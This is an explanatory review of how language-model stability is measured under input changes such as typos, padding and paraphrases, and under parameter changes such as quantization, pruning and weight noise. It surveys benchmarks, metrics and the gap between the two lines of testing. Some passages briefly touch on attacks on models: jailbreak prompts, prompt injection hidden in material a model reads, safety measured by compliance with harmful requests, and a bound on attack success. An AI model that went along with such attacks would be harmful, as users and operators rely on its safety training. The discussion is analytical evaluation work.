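# The lack of a common measure of language-model stability under input changes and parameter changes

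## Why input changes and parameter changes are tested separately

A large language model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible continuation. The result depends on the input text and the model's parameters, which are the numbers stored inside it, usually several billion of them. The output can change if someone misspells a word in the input, or alters the parameters by compressing the model to fit a cheaper graphics card. A model's stability is how little its output changes when its input or parameters change by a stated amount. Researchers have built many stability tests, but most cover only one kind of change, and scores for the two kinds can't be converted into each other.

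### From text to probabilities

Before the model processes text, a fixed routine cuts it into tokens, chunks that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A misspelled word usually breaks into different tokens from the correct one, and often into more of them, so a one-letter mistake can change several of the model's inputs. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (often thousands) that it looks up in a table, and everything it does after that is arithmetic on those numbers.

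The parameters, also called weights, are the stored numbers that this arithmetic multiplies and adds. Training sets them, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A model with "7B" in its name has about seven billion parameters.

The model computes one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn logits into probabilities, it raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two answer options, a difference of 0.85 gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a difference of 0.41 gives 0.6 and 0.4. The probabilities over all possible next tokens, or over a few answer options such as A to D, make up the output distribution. The number of possible whole answers grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the answer's length. That is far too many to list, so Ayadi, Daróczi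 and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, measure one token at a time and average the results.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard way to express how far one output distribution lies from another. For each option, take the natural logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one, weight it by the old probability, and add up:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

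If the probabilities of two options move from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4), or 0.108 − 0.086, which is about 0.022 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It also depends slightly on direction, and the move back from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.3) gives about 0.023 nats. Accuracy would not change in either case, because the first option remains the more likely one. A swap from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.7), which does change the answer, gives 0.34 nats.

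A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which one output of the model, such as the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, changes as that parameter moves slightly and the others stay fixed. If the slope for one parameter is 2, raising that parameter by 0.001 raises the output by about 0.002. A norm is the length of a list of numbers, usually the square root of the sum of their squares, so the list (3, 4) has norm 5. The norm of a gradient measures how steeply the output can change, and the norm of a change measures its size.

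### Where the changes come from

An input perturbation is a change to a model's input. Most of those that researchers study are ordinary typing accidents. Ayadi and colleagues built fifteen perturbations, nine character-level and six word-level, and applied them to questions such as "What is the capital of France?" The changes included swapped letters ("teh"), a neighboring key, a stray capital, an emoji, a repeated word, a slang term, and the word "France" in Chinese. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) also covers synonyms and full paraphrases, which can change a text's syntax while keeping its meaning. For models that accept images, perturbations also include blur, low resolution and missing patches. In *Breach in the Shield*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) masked ten pixels of a food-web diagram, chosen for their sensitivity and unrelated to the question, and the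 model Qwen-VL changed its answer from right to wrong.

A parameter perturbation is a change to a model's stored numbers, usually as a side effect of something an engineer did for another reason. Quantization rounds each parameter to store it in fewer bits; four bits allow only sixteen levels. Pruning sets some parameters to zero. Merging combines two models, in the simplest case by averaging their parameters. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data. Faulty hardware can also corrupt parameters, and *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) lists such faults alongside compression as a source of damage.

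A change to a word's embedding can be either an input perturbation or a parameter perturbation. Shifting the embedding in one prompt is an input perturbation and affects only that prompt. Shifting the word's entry in the lookup table is a parameter perturbation and affects every later prompt that contains the word. Parameter changes generally have this wider reach. Quantizing a model, for example, affects everyone who uses the quantized version, whereas a typo affects only one user's question.

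### The missing measure

Dai and colleagues presented their paper in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. In its section on related work, they write that the field has "a lack of unified metrics or frameworks" for stability to both input and parameter perturbations. They describe several separate lines of work. One concerns sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. For input perturbations they cite Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, and for parameter perturbations Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They also credit Wei and colleagues (2024) with a finer-grained approach, which used pruning techniques to find the neurons that matter for a model's safety and usefulness. As a unified metric, they propose first-order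 local influence (FI), which compares the change in a chosen objective with the distance the output distribution moves.

Dai and colleagues' descriptions of the two main examples need some correction. Blanchet and colleagues look for the smallest change to a dataset that raises a model's average loss to a chosen level, and they try the method on predictions of income, health insurance and COVID-19 mortality. None of these tasks involves prompts, though Dai and colleagues present the work as measuring the response to shifts in prompts. Peng and colleagues did work on language models, adding random noise to the weights of four open chat models of seven or eight billion parameters. Dai and colleagues summarize the result as robustness up to a threshold and sharp decline beyond it. That is true of safety, which Peng and colleagues measured by how often the model complied with harmful requests,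 but general capability was best in the untouched model and declined gradually from there.

Neither correction weakens the claim about the gap. If anything, the gap looks wider, because the leading example for input changes concerns a different kind of model.

Input changes and parameter changes have been tested in the same study, but without a common measure. *Smaller = Weaker?* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tests both on models that write code. It alters prompts by changing letter case, substituting synonyms, or translating the text into German and back, and in a separate experiment it adds random noise to the weights. The quantized models held up better in 51.59 percent of the prompt experiments, against 42.86 percent for the originals, and they also generally tolerated more weight noise. The study does not establish how much weight noise does as much harm as a translated prompt, or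 how a model would perform under both changes at once.

### How the split arose

Input changes and parameter changes are tested separately partly because text is discrete and parameters are continuous. The smallest possible edit to a text is one symbol, and even that can have a large effect. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of harmless edits, measured by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions. The full generated answer stayed the same for only 5 percent of the edited inputs. The paper attributes this to each token's dependence on all the tokens before it, which carries the effect of even one or two edits through the whole answer. With a parameter, an experimenter can make a change of 0.001, then 0.0001, and watch the effect shrink, and gradients describe this behavior. Researchers could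 therefore use calculus to study parameter changes, but to study prompt changes they had to make lists of edits and count failures.

Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so Dai and colleagues perturb the embeddings, which are continuous. This makes the test less realistic, because the shifted embedding will generally match no token that a user could type. Images have much less of this problem, because pixel brightness comes in fine steps and a slightly altered image is still one that somebody could upload.

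Limited access to models keeps the two kinds of test separate at least as much as the mathematics does. Most people reach the strongest commercial models through an API, which accepts a prompt and returns an answer, so they can change the prompt but cannot prune the model, add noise to its parameters or compute its gradients. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of sensitivity to prompts, could therefore include commercial frontier models. It found that perturbed prompts lowered their scores by about as many points as those of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Parameter tests are limited to open-weight models unless the developer runs them. Dai and colleagues list this as a limitation of their measure, which needs gradients and does not work on models that don't expose them.

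The people doing the testing also came from different fields and made different comparisons. Someone testing prompts compares one model's answers to clean and altered prompts, while someone testing compression compares the compressed model with the original on the same clean prompts. Ayadi and colleagues note that most compression research reports accuracy on standard benchmarks and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a sample of text. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reports that under quantization to 8 and 4 bits, Mistral-7B's perplexity hardly changed, while Orca2-7B's got markedly worse. *UniComp* (2026) also examined safety, privacy and fairness, and found that any of these can get worse in compressed models that still pass performance benchmarks.

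Security researchers count successful attacks. Statisticians like Blanchet and colleagues start from an observed dataset and a tolerable level of loss. Both baselines suit the questions these researchers were asking, but a drop of five points means something different against each.

Even the word "robustness" has shifted toward input changes. The survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) quotes an older machine-learning definition of robustness as the insensitivity of performance "to miscalculations of its parameters". Its own definition for language models is about prompts, and requires steady, accurate answers however the user phrases the question. The accompanying formula takes the worst case over perturbations of the data. It includes the parameters only as values to be chosen in training, and does not perturb them.

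Input changes and parameter changes are still studied separately, even when the studies find that much the same quantity is linked to failure, as two papers from the autumn of 2026 show. Wang and Bagci applied seven kinds of damage to the weights of eight models without changing the prompts. Short-answer tasks failed in nearly the same order whichever damage they used, and the tasks that failed early tended to have a small answer margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and its best rival (rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.73). In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the weights fixed and rewrote multiple-choice questions in six ways. They also found that the margin on the original question predicts failure. When a question that Qwen3-32B failed was paired at random with one it did not fail, a risk score based on the margin alone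 was higher for the failed question about 87 percent of the time.

Hu and colleagues compute their margin from logits, but for one-token answers a gap in logits equals a gap in log-probability, because the softmax denominator cancels. Even so, the evidence does not establish that one margin governs both kinds of failure. Wang and Bagci's result concerns whole tasks, and when they tried the margin on individual facts, it was a poor predictor of which ones compression would remove (correlations of 0.09 to 0.13). Neither team applied the other's kind of damage, so we can't determine from these papers whether the same questions would fail under both.

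Input tests and parameter tests also use different units. On the input side, a tester may count edited characters or words, or use a score such as the one in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which rates changes to the surface of the text on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the heavily changed tests. On the parameter side, testers measure quantization in bits, pruning in the share of parameters set to zero, and random noise in standard deviations. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that Qwen2.5-7B keeps an average safety score of at least 0.9 under noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 on its weights. Peng and colleagues scale their noise to the norm of each layer, and report that models are completely broken once the noise exceeds half that norm.

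One typo in a twenty-word question and noise of 0.003 per weight can both alter a model's output, but the two quantities have nothing else in common, so there is currently no way to say which change is larger. Input changes are difficult to rank even against each other. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compared several kinds of input perturbation and found that their order of severity depended on the metric.

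The two literatures come closest in how they measure changes in output. Zhang and colleagues name KL divergence as a possible distance between a model's results on clean and on perturbed data. In compression research, *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) uses it to compare quantized models with their originals, and finds that it rises with the share of answers that change. The two literatures therefore already have a shared way to express how far the output moved, but they have lacked one for the size of the input or parameter change that moved it.

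### What two separate tests can miss

Suppose a model is quantized to run on a phone, and its user makes typos. On some question, the original model with a clean prompt puts the right answer 0.85 logits ahead of the alternative, for a probability of 0.70. The typos alone reduce that lead by 0.5 logits, and so does quantization alone. The right answer therefore still leads, with a probability of 0.59, both in a prompt test on the original model and in a compression test with clean prompts, so the model passes both. On the phone, if the two effects add, the lead becomes −0.15 logits, the probability falls to 0.46, and the model gives the wrong answer.

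These numbers are invented, and the example assumes the simplest case, in which the two losses add up. Perturbing the input and the parameters at the same time (a joint perturbation) may do more or less harm than the sum. The published evidence is mixed. Pruning made the image classifiers in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) much more sensitive to corrupted pictures. However, Ayadi and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B handled typos no worse after 4-bit quantization, and Peng and colleagues found that slight weight noise makes many jailbreak prompts (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training) stop working.

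The choice of prompt can determine which of two compressed versions of a model looks better. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B recover when a software tool temporarily fails. On tasks that both versions could complete when no fault occurred, the 4-bit version was 50 points ahead under one set of instructions, and the 8-bit version was 35 points ahead under another. The instructions differed in more than wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrasing.

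## How to measure stability to changes in the input

Testing stability to input changes means choosing the alterations, checking that they preserve the input's meaning, setting their size, comparing the outputs, and combining the comparisons into a score. Published measures differ at every step. A poor choice at any step can make a stable model look unstable, or the reverse.

### Choosing the changes

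*Brittlebench*, by Romanou and colleagues, tests an unusually wide range of alterations. It damages words (typos, dropped words such as "of", split or merged words, extra spaces), pads the prompt with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end, adds context such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and paraphrases the text. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy on unaltered prompts, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, and the percentage points it lost under the most harmful alteration of each kind.

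| Model | Clean accuracy | Word damage | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
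| Llama 3.1-70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 was the most stable of the eight models when tested with padding but the least stable when tested with paraphrases. A single alteration also changed the accuracy ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases.

The choice should therefore depend on how people will use the model. Typos and stray spaces are easy to generate with a script, and real users make them. Paraphrases cover more of the ways people differ in wording, but another language model usually writes them. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1-8B then scored two to three points higher on the paraphrases than on the original questions. They suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardizing the language. Any test where scores rise after paraphrasing may have the same problem.

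Some alterations to the input should change the model's answer. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid alters 100 grade-school math problems in seven ways. Six should not change the answer: paraphrase, noise, formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the model should refuse. That is worth testing, but it isn't stability in the sense of an unchanged output. When Golsefid pools all seven by severity, every model's accuracy drops sharply at the highest level (o4-mini falls from 0.98 on clean problems to 0.65), mainly because that level contains the problems with impossible premises, which nearly every model tries to solve. When all models' accuracy drops sharply at the same level, the tester should check what the tests at that level contain.

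### Checking that the meaning survives

If an alteration changes the right answer, the scorer will count a correct response as a failure. Romanou and colleagues therefore count an alteration as preserving meaning only if the right answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to find it. They had GPT-5 judge 2,400 examples of the four riskiest kinds of word damage, and it found that all but five (99.8 percent) met this standard. Three human experts labeled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94 percent of the time.

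The five failures involved small but important pieces of text. For example, a script split "greater than" or deleted a word that related two quantities. Such errors should make strong and weak models fail on the same questions, ones with logical or mathematical wording.

Golsefid screens more heavily. A script checks that the numbers are preserved, and for most kinds of alteration a language model checks that the new text still implies the old one. Another judge looks for changes in meaning. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 (79 percent) passed. The rejection rate is probably higher partly because a language model wrote these alterations, and it can stray further from the original than a script that swaps letters.

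### Setting the size

A perturbation budget is the stated maximum size of a change. Without one, a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. In the default *Brittlebench* settings, each word has a 50 percent chance of receiving a typo, so the losses in the table are far from the effect of a single typo. When Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typos given to two large models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos accumulated. When they varied the number of extra spaces and line breaks, accuracy changed irregularly, with little overall decline. Testing a single amount of change therefore gives only one point on a curve whose shape depends on the kind of change.

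Golsefid uses five levels of severity and assigns most tests to a level by measuring the finished text, whatever level the generator was asked for. The measure is the share of the character sequence that changed:

magnitude = 1 − 2M / T

Here M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. The question "What is the capital of France?" has 30 characters. Typing "teh" for "the" leaves 29 of them matching, so the magnitude is 1 − 58/60, or 0.03. Rewording the question as "Which city is the capital of France?" gives 0.12, almost four times as much, although the rewording is, if anything, easier to answer.

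Golsefid prefers this measure to embeddings because anyone can reproduce it exactly. That is a fair reason, but it measures how much the text changed, not difficulty. The boundaries between levels also differ between kinds of alteration, so a level-three paraphrase and a level-three set of typos may differ in size.

### Comparing the outputs

The simplest method is to compare whether each answer is right or wrong before and after the input changes. This works for any model that returns text, including commercial ones, but it doesn't detect a switch from one wrong answer to another or any shift in probability that leaves the top answer unchanged.

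Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations*, proposes a finer comparison called R_stab. The model first answers the original prompt x, always choosing the most probable token, and this answer becomes a fixed reference. The tester then feeds the reference to the model token by token, once after x and once after an altered prompt x′, and records the output distribution p at each step t. Both runs follow the same text, so a difference at step 30 comes from the prompt and can't come from an earlier fork in the answer. The differences are averaged over the T steps, and the worst altered prompt counts:

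D_T(x, x′) = (1/T) Σ D(p_t(·|x), p_t(·|x′))

R_stab = average over x of [1 − max D_T(x, x′)]

The maximum runs over every x′ within a chosen edit distance of x. For D, Maloyan uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. With base-2 logarithms, it always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the KL divergence between two distributions can be infinite when one gives a token zero probability and the other doesn't.

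An R_stab of 1 means that no alteration within the budget changes the probabilities. The model's answers can change even when R_stab is only a little below 1. If the probabilities of a one-token answer swap from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.7), the divergence is only 0.12, so the prompt still contributes 0.88 even though its answer has flipped.

Maloyan also proves a theorem that links stability to security, but it concerns a different quantity, R_class, which is the share of prompts for which no alteration within the budget changes the model's final decision. If the model never gives a harmful output on clean prompts, an attacker who stays within the budget can succeed only by changing a decision. This is possible only on the remaining prompts, so the chance of a successful attack is at most 1 − R_class.

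Jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) generally fall outside the theorem, because they add far more text than a small budget allows. The theorem also does not cover R_stab, and Maloyan leaves the link between them as an open problem. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits how much the probability of a bad answer can change when the distributions over whole answers are close, but D_T averages over single tokens along one reference answer.

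The only estimate of R_stab so far departs from its definition. On 20 prompts with five light edits each, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.115. Maloyan queried the model through an API and let it generate both answers freely, without the fixed reference. Once the answers differ, each later step compares unrelated words, which probably pushes the score well below its proper value. A tester would see the divergence jump at the first differing word and stay high. The calculation also used only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, which Maloyan expects to raise the score.

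A model that samples its answers at random can produce different outputs from identical prompts. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba et al., 2025) therefore uses a statistical test to determine whether the distribution of outputs has shifted. The test can be applied to an altered prompt or a different variant of the model, so it covers both input and parameter changes, but it does not measure the size of either change.

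### When the scoring creates the instability

Tests with FormatSpread, a 2024 method that varies only separators, capital letters and spacing, showed accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between equivalent prompts, according to the review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026). Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. A script that looks for one exact phrase rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Another common scoring method compares the probabilities of fixed answer options and ignores what the model would have written.

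Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They scored responses by the usual rules and, where possible, also with a language-model judge that saw the question, the correct answer and the response. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 under the usual rules and 0.005 under the judge. The average rank correlation between templates for the four open-weight models rose from 0.30 under the rules to 0.92 under the judge. Rules can also work well if they recognize equivalent answers. On the MATH benchmark, where they check whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent, the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method.

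This objection is strong against claims about average accuracy but weaker for individual questions. Human annotators checked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and 73 percent of the questions were answered either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52 percent. Hua and colleagues present these numbers as evidence of stability, but about a quarter of the questions overall still changed between right and wrong. The study varied only the template, so it provides little evidence about typos.

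Newer benchmarks are designed to score more tolerantly. Romanou and colleagues let the model reason freely and then read only the letter inside an answer tag. Golsefid's script accepts several formats and, if it finds none of them, takes the last number in the response.

Tags don't remove the problem entirely. When the prompt included worked examples and had quotation marks at each end, Llama 3.1-8B scored 10.7 percent, down from 33.1. Guessing would give roughly 20 to 25 percent on questions with four or five options, so many of the responses probably contained no readable tag. Typos, dropped words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 5.1 points on average in the main results, but by only 2.8 in a separate analysis that left out questions with unreadable answers. Missing tags may explain some of this gap, but it is unclear how much because the two analyses also differ in other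 ways.

It is harder to say what counts as an artifact in code generation. Word damage cut Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 37.2 to 0.9 percent, because the model copied split words such as "numbe r" into its code. The intended logic was often intact, but the program would not run, and a user would rightly call that a failure.

### Combining the results

Romanou and colleagues separate the effect of the prompt from the difficulty of the task. They record each answer as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, for every question under every alteration, and split the variance:

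total variance = variance between questions' average scores + average variance within a question

The variance between questions reflects difficulty, since some questions are easy or hard for the model however they are presented. The variance within a question reflects the prompt, and the brittleness score is its share of the total variance. Suppose a model gets one question right in all four versions and another in two of four. Their average scores are 1 and 0.5, so the variance between questions is 0.0625. The variances within the questions are 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125. Brittleness is 0.125 / (0.0625 + 0.125), or 67 percent.

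By this measure, prompt changes account for about half the variance in most of the open-weight models, and for more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The share is over half on MMLU and GPQA, but difficulty accounts for more of the variance than prompt changes do on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks. These are upper bounds, because each prompt was run once and ordinary run-to-run variation counts as brittleness.

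A share can mislead when the total is small. A model that always answers 99 of 100 questions correctly, and gets the last one right half the time, has a brittleness of 50 percent. The score should therefore be reported with the loss in points. But each loss is the worst result in its group, so word damage, which has six kinds, has more chances to produce a bad result than padding, which has three. The losses are also imprecise. The 95 percent interval for word damage runs from 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5 and from 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude Opus 4.5, and these intervals are too wide to show which model is more stable.

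Golsefid combines results into a Stability score, which is accuracy with each test weighted by its magnitude:

Stability = Σ (correctness × magnitude) / Σ magnitude

If a model passes a test of magnitude 0.4 and fails one of magnitude 0.1, its Stability is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, while its accuracy is 0.5. If it fails the first and passes the second, its Stability is 0.2. Weighting by magnitude makes sense to the extent that larger changes are harder, and the question about France is a reason to doubt that they are.

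Despite its name, the score measures correctness, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to every version scores 0. Judging stability therefore requires comparing the score with the model's clean accuracy. Phi4-mini scores 0.73 on formatting changes and has a clean accuracy of 0.72, so the formatting changes did no visible harm. On noisy text it scores 0.47, a real drop from its clean accuracy.

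Golsefid's Collapse Point is the lowest severity level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80 percent of its accuracy on clean inputs. All four models tested reached this point under conflicting instructions, GPT-4o-mini at level two and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash only at level five.

Averages over questions can also hide instability. If a model gets question A right and question B wrong under one wording, and the reverse under another, its accuracy is 0.5 under both and the spread is zero, even though both results changed. Sadrieh finds that this interaction between wording and question accounts for 54 percent of the variability in results on individual questions, and more than 70 percent on some tasks. A tester can detect this instability by reporting, alongside the average loss, the share of questions whose result changed.

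### The reverse question

The measures so far fix the change and observe the damage. Blanchet and colleagues fix the damage and look for the smallest change to the data that causes it:

stability = lowest cost of altering the data, such that average loss ≥ r

The threshold r might be an error rate of 30 percent, which can be reached by corrupting examples or by reweighting them, meaning changing how much each one counts. Corrupting an example carries a penalty of θ₁ times the squared distance it moves, and reweighting carries a penalty scaled by θ₂. Reweighting represents a shift in the population, such as more questions from one group of users. An infinite θ₁ rules out corruption, and an infinite θ₂ rules out reweighting.

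Suppose only corruption is allowed and a model classifies ten examples correctly. The squared distances from these examples to the nearest inputs it would misclassify are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The smallest change that produces a 30 percent error rate moves the three closest examples. Its size, averaged over all ten examples, is θ₁ × (1 + 2 + 3) / 10, or 0.6θ₁. Allowing reweighting adds far more possible changes, but Blanchet and colleagues prove that the smallest can be found by searching over a single number, provided these distances are known.

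The advantage of this measure is that the tester specifies how much failure is tolerable, which the operator of a system may well know, instead of guessing a perturbation budget. The tester still has to set the penalties for corrupting and reweighting examples, and these affect the result. On income data, networks trained against corrupted examples were the most stable when the corruption penalty was low, but training that emphasized the worst-predicted examples did better when the reweighting penalty was low.

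The same four researchers later extended the method to prompts. Liu, Li and colleagues, in *Stability Evaluation of Large Language Models via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, price a rewording by its distance from the original in an embedding space, multiplied by the ratio of the two lengths in tokens. If GPT-4 judges that the question is no longer the same, the price is infinite. (The printed formula uses cosine similarity where the text describes a distance. Taken literally, it would make the closest rewordings the most expensive.)

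One language model proposes rewordings and another checks whether the target model fails on them. The search may miss a smaller rewording that also causes a failure, so the model may be less stable than its score suggests. Liu and colleagues compared open-weight models on harmful requests and on 1,000 ordinary questions, and the rankings changed with how the size of a rewording was measured and with the chosen error rate.

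Liu and colleagues measure the size of an input change as embedding distance times a ratio of lengths. Maloyan counts edits, Golsefid uses the share of characters changed, and Romanou and colleagues set the probability that a word gets a typo. A quantized model can receive exactly the same prompt as the original, so quantization counts as a change of size zero on all of these scales.

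## How to measure stability to changes in the parameters

To test stability to parameter changes, the tester chooses the kind and size of change, makes several altered copies of the model, runs the same benchmarks on each, and finds the size at which scores fall. The kind of change matters because moving the parameters a short distance in one direction can do more harm than moving them a hundred times farther in another.

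### Choosing the change

The tester can add random noise, search for the most harmful change, or apply a real operation such as quantization. The random-noise test adds a small independent draw from a normal distribution to every parameter. It is the easiest test to run and doesn't require guessing what someone will later do to the model. Searching for the most harmful change requires gradients and test data. Some targeted tests instead remove chosen parameters. For example, Dai and colleagues remove those that FI ranks highest.

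Testing a model under a real operation, such as quantization, measures its stability most directly, but only for that operation, which the tester has to specify fully. Pandey, Chavan and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models*, quantized a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to 4 bits, rounding both its weights and its activations (the intermediate values a model computes as it runs). Perplexity was 10.7 with the SpinQuant method, 105 with AWQ and 454 with GPTQ. At 8 bits, it was between 8 and 10 with all three. Describing the test only as "4-bit quantization" would therefore leave out most of what determined the result.

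A tester can also confine the change to one part of the model. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) adds noise to one of 40 layers at a time. It tests ten noise levels and ten shares of the layer's units, with 50 random draws for each combination. This locates the fragile layers but requires 200,000 altered copies of the model.

### Setting the size

The simplest perturbation budget uses noise with the same standard deviation for every weight. In a model with seven billion weights, a standard deviation of 0.003 gives a total change with a norm of about 0.003 × √7,000,000,000, or 251. But typical weight sizes differ between layers, so the same noise may be much larger relative to the weights in some layers than in others.

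Peng and colleagues therefore scale the noise to each layer. They draw a random direction d, shrink it to length 1 within each layer, and multiply it by the norm of that layer's weights θ:

change to layer i = α × (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖

With α = 0.1, every layer moves by 10 percent of its own norm. If the weights in a layer have a root-mean-square size of 0.02, this equals noise of 0.002 per weight, so a reader who knows the layer norms can convert one budget into the other. Scaling by layer also reduces the rescaling problem, in which two models with identical outputs have weights of different sizes.

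Other tests set the noise level differently. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) scales noise to the standard deviation of each weight matrix, and the study of aphasia-like failures multiplies each weight by a random factor. A noise level means little unless the report also states the rule used to set it.

### Drawing samples and repeating the benchmarks

Each random draw produces a different altered copy, and the number of copies needed depends on the claim. Peng and colleagues found that their average over three directions was close to the average over eight. A claim about most directions requires more copies. If all n copies pass, the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put limits on an unknown proportion, shows with 99 percent confidence that the share of all directions that would pass is at least 0.005 raised to the power 1/n. This lower limit is 17 percent for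 three copies and 90 percent for 50.

*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* uses the same random draw of noise at every noise level, so differences along the curve come from the size of the change rather than chance differences between draws. As with input tests, the tester should also compare each noisy score with the model's clean score, as *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) does for two types of language model under weight noise.

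*Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that around large, well-trained models, a substantial share of random weight changes improve performance on a given task. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) get the same or better results on most reasoning tasks by adding a random bias to the output logits and leaving the weights unchanged. Their analysis finds that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the logits. In a stability test, gains and losses can cancel and leave an average score change near zero, so the report should also include the spread across random weight changes.

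### Flat scores, then a fall

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, by Chen, Wei and colleagues, finds that benchmark scores often stay flat as noise grows and then drop sharply. The flat region is the basin. In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at its maximum of 1 up to noise of 0.001 per weight. Mathematics stayed at 0.84 and basic ability, measured with the MMLU benchmark, at 0.76 up to 0.0015. Coding declined before it collapsed:

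| Noise per weight | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

The model therefore has a different threshold for each ability, and a tester who measured only safety would have missed the early losses in coding. The width of the basin also varies with model size. Qwen2.5-0.5B has hardly any basin, and the 32-billion-parameter version has one nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter version's.

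The flatness depends partly on the scoring method. Chen and colleagues count generated answers as right or wrong, but the same model's curve was smooth when they used a benchmark based on likelihoods. They say this difference in scoring explains why Peng and colleagues saw general capability decline gradually. Inside the basin, the model's sentences often changed while its final answer stayed correct. A tester who wants to detect such changes before answers flip should also record KL divergence.

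Using 100,000 samples, Chen and colleagues report with 99 percent confidence that more than 90 percent of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at noise of 0.01. That is hard to reconcile with their raw results, in which the safety score stayed constant only up to 0.001 and the model had lost its coding ability by 0.006. The paper also gives both 0.01 and 0.03 for what seems to be the same experiment. The basin shape is well supported, but anyone who needs a threshold for a particular model should measure it again.

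### A link from weight noise to input changes

Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee from the basin. Suppose a model scores p on average (on a scale from 0 to 1) under noise of standard deviation σ. If its parameters then move any distance in any direction, and the tester adds the same noise again, the average score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − distance / σ)

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score is 0.61 after a move of 0.003 and 0.02 after a move of 0.01. These distances are for the whole model, so the guarantee covers only very small changes. The shortest fine-tuning run the paper lists moved Qwen2.5-7B by 0.071.

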